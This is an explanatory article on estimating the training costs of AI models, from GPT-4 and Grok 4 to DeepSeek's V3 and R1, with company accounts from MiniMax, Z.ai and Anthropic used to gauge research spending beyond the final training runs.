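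The figures for staff's share of the cost are rough estimates. Cottier and colleagues counted the people each developer had credited, guessed how much of their time they had spent on the model, with a median of 20 per cent for three of the four models, and multiplied the result by a typical salary and shareholding. Google credited 941 people for Gemini and OpenAI credited 284 for GPT-4, so a company that credits more of its employees can seem to have spent more on them. Cottier and colleagues think the 49 per cent staff share they found for Gemini Ultra is unusually high for this reason, and because Google's chips were cheap.

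### Four prices for GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues estimated three of the four kinds of cost for GPT-4. The fourth, the cloud price, comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, for which Epoch AI did the calculations.

| Estimate | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Hardware value used up in the final run, plus energy | What would it cost the owner of the chips to repeat the run? |
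| $78 million | The final run at cloud rental prices | What would a developer without chips pay to repeat it? |
| About $90 million | Hardware value used up over the whole development, without staff | What did the computing for the project cost, experiments included? |
| $800 million | The purchase of the cluster | How much would a newcomer have to spend on hardware before starting? |

The estimates are consistent with one another. Multiplying $40 million by 2.2, the median allowance for experiments and failed runs, gives $88 million. OpenAI has not disclosed how many chips it used, but if they were A100s at $30,600 each, $800 million would buy about 26,000. At 69 cents per chip-hour, running that many for three months would cost about $40 million.

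The relevant range for judging whether a developer can afford to retrain is $40 million to $78 million. OpenAI trained on Microsoft's chips under a private agreement, so what it paid is unknown but was probably less than the public rental price. The $800 million figure matters only to a company that has no cluster and cannot rent one.

The first three figures are all below the "more than $100 million" that Altman gave, but adding staff costs brings the total above it. If hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of GPT-4's development cost, as it did across the four models, the whole project cost between $140 million and $190 million. Altman's remark therefore fits the whole project best. However, the final run alone could also have cost more than $100 million, because the margin of error on the $40 million estimate runs from $12 million to $160 million.

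Stanford HAI's chart labels GPT-4 with a cost of $78,352,034. Only the first digit or so of that number carries information.

### Where the errors come from

Cottier and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by varying all the inputs at once in a simulation. For models trained on Nvidia's chips, the amortised cost should lie between 0.3 and 4 times the estimate 90% of the time. For models trained on TPUs, the range is 0.2 to 5 times the estimate. The price of a whole cluster of Nvidia chips is easier to estimate, and that estimate should be right to within a factor of two.

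Much of the uncertainty in a run's cost comes from estimates of chip-hours, which Cottier and colleagues consider accurate only to within a factor of three. For example, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in 2025, on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. It put the length of the run at between 90 and 165 days. Together, these ranges give between 86 million and 396 million chip-hours. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, the run could have cost anything from $130 million to $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either end, since all three inputs would have to be at their lowest or all at their highest, but the range is wide even though Epoch AI knew the run's probable location and approximate dates.

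When a developer discloses nothing about its hardware, estimators have to guess the hardware's utilisation and sometimes the amount of computation. Epoch AI inferred the computation for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the model's benchmark scores. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it used Anthropic's comments that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to estimate that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using that range to estimate the model's training cost would be circular, because the range was itself derived from the cost.

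Even when a developer publishes its chip-hours, the hourly price remains uncertain. Meta reported 1.72 million A100-hours for the largest Llama 2 model. Stanford HAI estimated the cost of that run at $3.9 million in 2024, or $2.29 per chip-hour, and at $3 million the next year, or about $1.74 per chip-hour. Meta's chip-hour figure had not changed, so Stanford HAI probably used a lower hourly price.

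TPUs are hard to price because Google has never sold the versions in the study. It rents some of them out, but nobody outside the company knows what they cost Google. Cottier and colleagues made two estimates. The lower one starts with the cost of manufacturing an H100 and reduces it according to how much slower the TPU is. The higher one is the price of an Nvidia chip of similar performance, which includes Nvidia's profit. For the TPU v4, the estimates were $2,203 and $12,119, and Cottier and colleagues used a middle value of about $5,200.

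Whether Gemini Ultra cost less to train than GPT-4 depends on whether the estimate uses amortised costs or cloud prices. The amortised estimates are $30 million for Gemini Ultra and $40 million for GPT-4, while the estimates at cloud prices are $191 million for Gemini Ultra and $78 million for GPT-4. Google's rental prices include a margin that Google does not charge itself, which explains part of the sixfold gap between Gemini Ultra's two figures. However, if a TPU cost Google as much as a similar Nvidia chip, Gemini Ultra's amortised figure would rise to around $65 million, making it the more expensive model by both methods.

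Errors in depreciation matter much less. Varying the depreciation rate across its plausible range lowers the estimates by up to 15 per cent or raises them by up to 10 per cent. An extreme rate, about twice as fast, raises them by 30 per cent. The effect is small because hardware that depreciates faster is worth less when the run begins but loses a larger share of its value during the run. Changing the assumed dates of purchase and training moves the estimates by no more than 10 per cent.

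The figures omit the cost of training data, buildings, the data centre's maintenance staff, and interest on any loan taken out to buy the chips. These omissions make the estimates too low, and nobody has worked out by how much.

### Errors in one price and errors in the trend

The growth rate is more reliable than any single cost estimate. If every estimate is too low by the same proportion, the growth rate stays the same. Different assumptions about depreciation rates and purchase dates therefore left it almost unchanged. Buildings and data would affect it only if their share of the cost had changed over the years. Errors in the estimated chip-hours of individual models should largely cancel out across the 41 models, unless the estimates for recent models are all wrong in the same direction.

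Estimates for newer models might be less accurate because developers have become more secretive. Suppose the estimates for 2016 were right and those for 2023 were all too low by a factor of three. Growth of 2.4 times a year over seven years multiplies costs by about 460, so the true multiple would be about 1,380, or 2.8 times a year. A threefold error in the 2023 estimates would therefore change the growth rate by less than a fifth and keep it inside the published interval.

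The TPU estimates are an exception, because leaving out Google's models with estimated TPU costs raises growth to 2.9 or 3.0 times a year (the paper's text and table differ). Google's models make up nearly half of the list, and the 22 models that remain after the exclusion lie closer to a straight trend. Either Google's costs rose more slowly than other developers' or the TPU estimates are wrong in a way that changes over time, and there is not enough public information to determine which.

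The estimated growth rate also depends somewhat on which models are included. Using the top 3, 5 or 20 models at each date instead of the top 10 gave similar growth. Choosing the models furthest above the long-run trend in computation gave slower growth, but that method excludes many early models.

### Checking the estimates against disclosed costs

Few developers have published both the chip-hours and the cost of a training run. Cottier and colleagues found two models, both about the size of GPT-3, for which they could compare their results with an independent figure.

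| Model | Cost from the developer's records | Cloud-price estimate | Amortised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, from an international research project | About $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8–0.9 million |
| OPT-175B, from Meta | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

The BLOOM figure is itself an estimate. The final training run used 37 per cent of the project's energy, so Cottier and colleagues assigned it 37 per cent of a grant of about three million. For OPT-175B, Meta's training log lists a rate of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours.

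The amortised method underestimated the cost both times, for OPT-175B by a factor of almost three. That is still within the stated margin, but it suggests the method may understate what developers pay. Neither case tests the hardest step, which is guessing the chip-hours of a run that a company keeps secret.

Llama 3.1 405B is a more useful test because it is far larger. Meta released it in July 2024 and disclosed that training took 30.84 million H100-hours. By the six-operation rule, training 405 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To do that in the disclosed hours, the chips would have run at 33 per cent utilisation, which is credible. At $2 to $3 per H100-hour, the run cost between $62 million and $93 million.

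Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* estimates that the same model cost $170 million to train, also at cloud prices. Dividing that by Meta's chip-hours gives $5.51 per chip-hour. The report does not state an hourly price or the number of chip-hours alongside its figure, so readers have to infer the reason for the gap.

A different count of chip-hours would explain little of it. Stanford HAI says the run lasted about 90 days. In that time, a cluster of 16,000 chips, roughly the size Meta described, would supply 34.6 million chip-hours, and $170 million would still work out to $4.92 per chip-hour. Inflation explains even less, since adjusting for it between the two editions raised GPT-4's estimated cost only from $78 million to $79 million.

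The price is the likelier cause. Stanford HAI cites Cottier and colleagues' paper for its estimates, and the method in that paper uses the rental rate from about the time the developer would have obtained its chips. For Llama 3.1 that was early 2024, when H100s were scarce and the large cloud companies listed them at high prices. Meta did not pay those prices, because it trained the model on its own clusters. Cloud prices are on average twice the amortised cost, and half of $170 million is $85 million, which is within the range calculated at $2 to $3 an hour.

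Renting the chip-hours Meta used would cost $84.5 million at $2.74 an hour, the average H100 rental rate in mid-October 2026. The $170 million is a fair estimate of what a customer of a large cloud company might have paid in early 2024, but it is about twice what retraining the model would cost now.

### The most expensive run since then

Epoch AI's highest published estimate for a single run is $490 million, for the final training run of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

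Two methods give the same estimate of $490 million for training Grok 4. One multiplies 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20. The other adds the depreciation of purchased chips to the price of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. For models up to 2023, renting had looked about twice as expensive as owning. The match for Grok 4 suggests that H100 rents had fallen close to the cost of ownership.

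Both methods again use the same chip-hours, which Epoch AI derived from xAI's vague public statements about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much more computation went into Grok 4. If the chip-hours are accurate only to within a factor of three, the run cost between about $160 million and $1.5 billion. Epoch AI's figures are also somewhat hard to reconcile. Its separate overview puts the computation at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that much in 246 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to reach 57 per cent of their 16-bit peak, which is unusually high for a large run. Either one of the numbers is somewhat off or xAI used the faster 8-bit format for part of the run.

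A change in hourly price can hide growth in computing time. Grok 4 took eight times as many H100-hours to train as Llama 3.1, but its cost of $490 million is only 2.9 times the $170 million that the AI Index gives for Llama 3.1. At $2 an hour for both, Llama 3.1 would cost $62 million, about an eighth of Grok 4's cost.

The record may be out of date. Epoch AI's overview, with data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to the same month and finds that the cost has grown about tenfold since GPT-4, after adjusting for inflation, which would put it at around $400 million, roughly in line with the Grok 4 estimate. But the database has costs for only some models, so a company that discloses nothing can break the record unnoticed.

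Developers now disclose less about how they train their models. In 2025, Stanford HAI noted that Llama 3.1 was one of the few 2024 models whose cost Epoch AI could estimate. Its *AI Index Report 2026* no longer includes training costs in the research and development chapter, where earlier editions had them. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times of several of their largest models.

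The 2026 edition of the AI Index estimates the carbon emissions from training Grok 4 at 72,816 tons. Epoch AI's estimate is about 154,000 tons, more than twice as much, even though the AI Index takes much of its data on models from Epoch AI. If the whole difference came from the chip-hours, the lower figure would imply a cost of about $230 million. But the difference could just as well come from different assumptions about power use or fuel.

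Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, shows training costs growing 3.5 times a year, faster than the 2024 paper's estimate. The dashboard gives no interval or method for this figure, but the figure is close to what Epoch AI's other trends imply. Training computation has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and the performance that a dollar spent on chips buys has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year.

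The cost of the most expensive known training run grew about 2.9-fold a year, from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $490 million for Grok 4 in July 2025. Starting from GPT-4, the 2024 paper's trend would have reached about $310 million by July 2025, and growth of 3.5-fold a year would have reached about $740 million. Grok 4's chip-hours are uncertain by a factor of three, so its estimated cost is compatible with either rate.

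## 2025: DeepSeek's 5.6-million-dollar training run

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, just over 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The figure unsettled the stock market six months before xAI released Grok 4.

The $5.6 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. It calculated the cost by multiplying the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

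| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension (training on longer passages) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This is the cloud-price cost of a final training run. DeepSeek wrote in the same paragraph that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation removes one part of a design to see what difference it makes.)

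The $10,000 for post-training covers fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that aligned V3 with human preferences. The figure is so low partly because V3 learned to reason from the output of another DeepSeek model, from the R1 series, whose training cost isn't included in the table. The table also excludes any payments for human-written data.

The $5.6 million total assumes that each chip rents for $2 an hour, but DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres and did not pay that price. At $1.50 an hour the total would be $4.2 million, and at $3 it would be $8.4 million. Buying the cluster would cost far more. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, estimates that the network alone costs about $4,390 per chip. For the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used, that is $9 million, which is more than the estimate for the whole run.

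### Checking the figure

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the six-operation rule gives

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

**3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip**

That is about 35 per cent of the H800's peak in 16-bit format, an ordinary utilisation for a large run.

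Zhao and colleagues measured a slightly higher speed, 3.85 × 10¹⁴. The rule leaves out some of the computation in attention. When they included it, they counted 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion. With that count, the calculation above gives 3.86 × 10¹⁴, almost exactly what they measured. They also reported that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours.

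The numbers are consistent with one another, but they all come from DeepSeek. The pretraining total is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek gives for each trillion tokens, so DeepSeek probably calculated it from a typical speed rather than adding up logged hours. That calculation would miss any time lost to breakdowns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the figure at face value in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, but noted that outsiders can verify the model's size and not the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text, the run would have cost twice as much.

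### How DeepSeek kept the cost low

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about the same amount of text as V3 but needed nearly 12 times as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. Most of the difference comes from the number of active parameters. Llama uses all 405 billion for every token, which takes 2,448 billion operations by Zhao and colleagues' count, about ten times as many as V3. The rest comes from speed, since each of DeepSeek's chips did about 17 per cent more work per second than Meta's.

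In most of V3's layers, a small routing calculation scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, plus one expert that handles every token. If too many tokens go to the same experts, the chips that hold them fall behind and the others wait. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on adding a small adjustment to each expert's score. After each step, the training program lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

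DeepSeek also did most of the matrix multiplication in an 8-bit format, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16 bits. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values. If thousands of numbers share one scale, a single very large number stretches it and the small ones lose precision. DeepSeek therefore gave each group of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale. It kept attention and a few other sensitive parts in more precise formats. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit training.

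The third saving came from overlapping communication with computation. V3's experts are spread across many chips, so tokens constantly travel between them, and moving the data took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, splits the work into small pieces and computes on one piece while the data for another is in transit. Without any overlap, the run could have taken almost twice as long and cost nearly $11 million. Chips still stood idle for about a tenth of each training step while the pipeline filled and emptied, according to measurements by Zhao and colleagues.

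### The reaction in January 2025

V3 came out in December 2024, but the wider public noticed DeepSeek only in late January, after it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Nvidia then lost about 17 per cent of its market value, a record one-day loss of $600 billion according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim*. Investors feared that if a start-up could build such a model without spending billions on Nvidia's chips, other companies could too. TechSpot presented the low cost as a claim about R1, but DeepSeek had given the figure for V3.

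People who thought frontier ability had become cheap had good evidence. DeepSeek released V3's weights, so anyone could test the model, and DeepSeek's own tests put it level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of standard benchmarks. The chip-hours are consistent with the model's size, and DeepSeek published much of its method. Amodei, a competitor, called the innovations genuine and judged V3 close to US models seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost. Someone who already has the recipe could repeat the training run for about $5.6 million.

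Critics replied that the price of one run is a poor guide to the cost of developing a model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data. DeepSeek had itself said that the figure excluded these, so the main mistake was comparing it with the total spending of US companies.

The most detailed estimate of DeepSeek's resources came from SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were H20s, a less powerful version for the Chinese market. They estimated that the servers cost $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. The H800s and H100s alone could supply V3's chip-hours in under six days, which would leave most of their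 time for other work. Patel and colleagues cite multi-head latent attention as an example, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs when answering. A team spent several months and many chip-hours developing it, and V3 inherited it from an earlier model.

The $1.6 billion that TechSpot called the "true" cost is also not what V3 cost, because DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the two companies also use them for trading and serving users, and the chips remain after the run. Patel and colleagues were more confident that hardware spending over the company's history was well above $500 million. The ratios in the first section suggest that V3's computation cost about $12 million including experiments, or about $20 million with staff. These are rough guesses, since the ratios come from other companies.

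### Amodei's comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Amodei compared V3's training run with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time. He disclosed that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train and denied rumours that its training had involved a larger, more expensive model. Anthropic had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote, while DeepSeek trained V3 in late 2024.

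Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given ability falls about fourfold a year, so by the time of V3, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three or four times less. He considered V3 somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which accounted for another factor of two. By that reasoning, a model like V3 should cost about eight times less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 was 5.4 times cheaper if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, and eight times cheaper if it cost $45 million. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

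The conclusion depends heavily on the fourfold rate. Amodei's team had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms alone made training 1.68 times cheaper each year. At that rate, V3 would have been expected to be only about three times cheaper, and DeepSeek would have been ahead of the trend. Amodei thought progress had sped up since, and the older rate excludes gains from better hardware and more efficient use of it. He also had an interest in the answer, since he headed a competitor and his essay argued for tighter export controls. Still, his disclosure makes it hard to maintain that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost others billions. The difference in cost between the two runs was probably less than tenfold.

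### The $294,000 for R1

In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in a peer-reviewed *Nature* article that R1 cost $294,000 to train, a figure missing from the January version. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, the training used 512 H800s. At $2 an hour per chip, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours, or about 12 days on those chips.

HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* reports about 198 hours of training for R1-Zero, a preliminary version, and 80 hours for R1 itself. It lists 648 chips, apparently a garbled "64 × 8", which is 512. With 512 chips, the two runs cost $285,000 of the $294,000 total, so the total includes almost nothing for experiments or failed attempts.

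The $294,000 figure also leaves out the cost of V3, the model from which R1's training started. V3 had cost about $6 million, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out. The $294,000 covered only teaching a finished model to reason, and adds about 5 per cent to the cost of V3. CTV News mentioned it alongside Altman's remark that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but Altman was talking about the earlier stage of training, which the $294,000 excludes.

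In January, Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek did not disclose how much computation R1 took because others could use the figure to work out how many chips the company had. A run of twelve days on 512 chips gives very little indication of that total. Amodei had guessed that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap", because developers had only just begun spending on this kind of reinforcement learning and small sums still produced large gains. He expected companies to raise that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

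### What Chinese developers disclosed in 2026

The V3 report gave the model's chip-hours in its abstract. The abstract and introduction of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on DeepSeek's next generation of models, give only the models' sizes and the number of training tokens. These figures allow a rough estimate of pretraining costs, assuming the chips ran as fast as V3's and cost $2 an hour.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining computation | Pretraining cost |
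|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5.3 million (DeepSeek's figure) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About $4 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About $16 million |

V4 may well have trained at a different speed from V3. Its training was less smooth, with sudden jumps in the loss that forced DeepSeek to go back to earlier saved versions of the model. DeepSeek's fix slowed training by about 20 per cent while it was switched on, but the company says it was needed so rarely that the total training time hardly changed.

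Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, disclosed less about Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. According to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on a Chinese financial news site, Moonshot did not reveal the number or type of chips, the chip-hours or the number of training tokens. At V3's speed and price, training would cost about $1 million per trillion tokens, or about $33 million for a training set as large as V4-Pro's. 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3全栈开源，创下平台成立以来最快发布增长纪录* that Moonshot said training was 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous generation. That ratio cannot be converted into a cost without a baseline.

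Prices for users are easier to find. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports an off-peak price of $0.60 per million output tokens for a DeepSeek model from September 2026. Such prices depend on inference costs and the developer's desired profit, so they are weak evidence of training costs. More is known about the research budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that publish company accounts.

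### Why the best models cost more as a given ability gets cheaper

Amodei explained the two trends with a hypothetical example in which a $1 million model can solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Better methods and chips shift this curve, so that each level of ability costs less. The table extends his example by a year. The cost of each level of ability falls at his fourfold rate, and spending on the best model rises 3.5-fold, the growth in training costs on Epoch AI's dashboard.

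| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of solving 40 per cent of the tasks | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Share of tasks a $100 million model solves | 60 per cent | 72 per cent |
| Cost of the best model | $100 million | $350 million |
| Share of tasks the best model solves | 60 per cent | 83 per cent |

Amodei argued that companies put the whole efficiency gain into making models more capable, and then spend more on top, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. A developer could instead use the gain to build last year's best model for $25 million.

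DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about a quarter less pretraining computation than V3, yet its base model beat that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on 17 of the 24 benchmarks in *DeepSeek-V4*. It lost on some others, including a programming test where it trailed by seven points. DeepSeek used three times as much computation for V4-Pro, its strongest model, as for V3.

Most of the other evidence for falling costs is about the price of using models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about five- to tenfold a year, while much of the progress at the frontier has come from models that cost more to run. Training costs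 need not fall at the same rate, since competition and cheaper ways of serving a model also lower user prices.

Spending at the frontier has meanwhile kept rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending covers serving a fast-growing number of users as well as training.

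A developer that retrains a model benefits from the falling cost only if it changes the training recipe. At Amodei's rate, matching V3's ability two years later would cost about $350,000. Repeating DeepSeek's original run would take the same 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $7.6 million at the October 2026 H100 rental rate of $2.74 an hour, more than the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported.

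## 2025 to 2026: What company accounts show about the full cost

DeepSeek's $5.6 million estimate excluded research and experiments, and outsiders could only guess what those had cost. Company accounts partly fill this gap, because companies that sell shares to the public have to publish what they spend. Several AI developers published their accounts in 2026. Their totals are far larger than any estimate for a single training run, because they also cover failed experiments, research for later models and often the cost of serving users.

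### The share of research spending that goes to final runs

MiniMax and Z.ai began selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and each disclosed how much it had spent on computing for research and development. In March, Denain and Wu compared those sums with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the companies' released models. They also compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

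| Company | Research computing | Models counted | Final runs' share | Final runs' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $5 billion (2024) | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million (October 2024 to September 2025) | January to December 2025 | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million (July 2024 to June 2025) | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% | $27 million |

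The last column is the share multiplied by the spending. The companies spent the rest on experiments at various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research, and models they trained but never released.

The accounts supply only the two Chinese companies' spending, so Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They took the computation from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars using the ranges for utilisation and price given in the first section. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different random values, each time using one utilisation and one price for all the models, because they thought these depended mostly on the market and the period. An error in either therefore shifts every model's estimated cost in the same direction and does not average out.

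MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, or about $17 million, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. This is somewhat too low, since it removes the Hailuo runs but leaves the research behind them in the total. Adding Hailuo 02 back raises the share to 16 per cent if the run cost $5 million and 48 per cent if it cost $51 million. OpenAI's share is also uncertain. At the top of Epoch AI's ranges, GPT-4.5 alone would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24 per cent of the company's research computing. Final runs remain a minority of the spending in all these cases, but the order of the three companies could easily change.

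The spending periods don't quite match the model releases either. Companies pay for much of a model's research before its release, so Denain and Wu compared each spending period with the models released one quarter later. That delay is a guess, and it affects the result when costs are growing fast. If the cost of OpenAI's final runs was tripling every year, using a delay of two quarters instead of one would raise their total cost by about a third and their share from 9.6 to 12.6 per cent.

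The spending figures also have smaller problems. Z.ai's $216 million covers only fees to outside computing providers, and the company also has some of its own equipment, so its true share is probably a little lower. For MiniMax, a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for the full year from October 2024 through September 2025. One of the two figures is wrong unless MiniMax spent nothing in the last quarter of 2024.

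Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier, which can learn from the leaders, spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax spends a larger share than OpenAI, and it may have had direct help, since Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. But most of the difference disappears without the video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

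### Why the shares differ from the 2024 multiplier

Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as its final training run, with a median of 2.2. This implies that the final run accounts for 25 to 83 per cent of the total, and typically 45 per cent. Denain and Wu's figures for the final run's share correspond to multiples of 10.4 for OpenAI, 8.1 for Z.ai and 4.4 for MiniMax, all above the 2024 range.

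Part of the difference is that the 2024 multiplier covers only the work on one model, including its experiments and failed attempts. The company totals also include research that led nowhere and research for models that came out later or not at all. A fast-growing company spends much of each year's research money on the next year's larger models, so the current year's final runs make up a smaller share of the total.

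The two ratios also use different units. Cottier and colleagues multiply computation, while Denain and Wu compare dollars. A dollar usually buys less computation when spent on experiments than on a final run, because chips sit idle between experiments, jobs crash and researchers stop to look for bugs. Suppose a final run takes 1 unit of computation and the other work takes 1.2 units. If the other work runs at half the final run's utilisation, each unit of it costs twice as much, so the final run makes up 45 per cent of the computation but only 29 per cent of the cost.

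This explains some of the gap with MiniMax but not the much larger gap with OpenAI. Much of the evidence for the 2024 range dates from the period of GPT-3, and research may also have become a bigger part of the work since then.

The estimate for a particular model depends heavily on the ratio used. The computing for DeepSeek's V3, including experiments, comes to about $12 million with the 2.2 multiplier and $58 million with OpenAI's ratio. The lower figure is meant to be the cost of developing V3 itself, and the higher one is closer to the cost of running a whole research programme that produces such a model. Repeating the training run would cost DeepSeek less than either figure, because it would not need to repeat the experiments.

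### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October 2026. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results. Anthropic's largest operating expense, "compute and infrastructure", was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone.

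| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | $4.4 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.58 |
| October to December 2025 | About $3.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.69 |
| January to March 2026 | About $3.4 billion | $4.7 billion | $1.40 |
| April to June 2026 | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July to September 2026 | $9.9 billion | $17.0 billion | $1.72 |

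The two approximate figures are calculated from the others. The figure for the end of 2025 is revenue divided by the ratio reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and the figure for early 2026 is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent that much about every four days. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in this spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

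Anthropic's computing power probably grew more slowly than its computing bill in the latest quarter. The amended filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributes the quarter's operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. If the premium was 50 per cent, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and the quarter's computing bill would have been about $8.2 billion instead of $9.9 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the loss also includes $2 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. Computing made up 56 per cent of the $17.5 billion in operating expenses reported in the same article.

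Anthropic's computing expense is closest to what the first section called a cloud-price cost, though at privately negotiated rates. Anthropic has rented nearly all its chips. Tully found only $482 million of capital spending in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its computing bill. It now plans to buy some chips and put them in data centres that partners run for it. A company records the cost of a purchased chip gradually, as the chip loses value, so Anthropic's later accounts will come closer to an amortised cost. A fall in its computing expense after the change would not necessarily mean that it was doing less computing.

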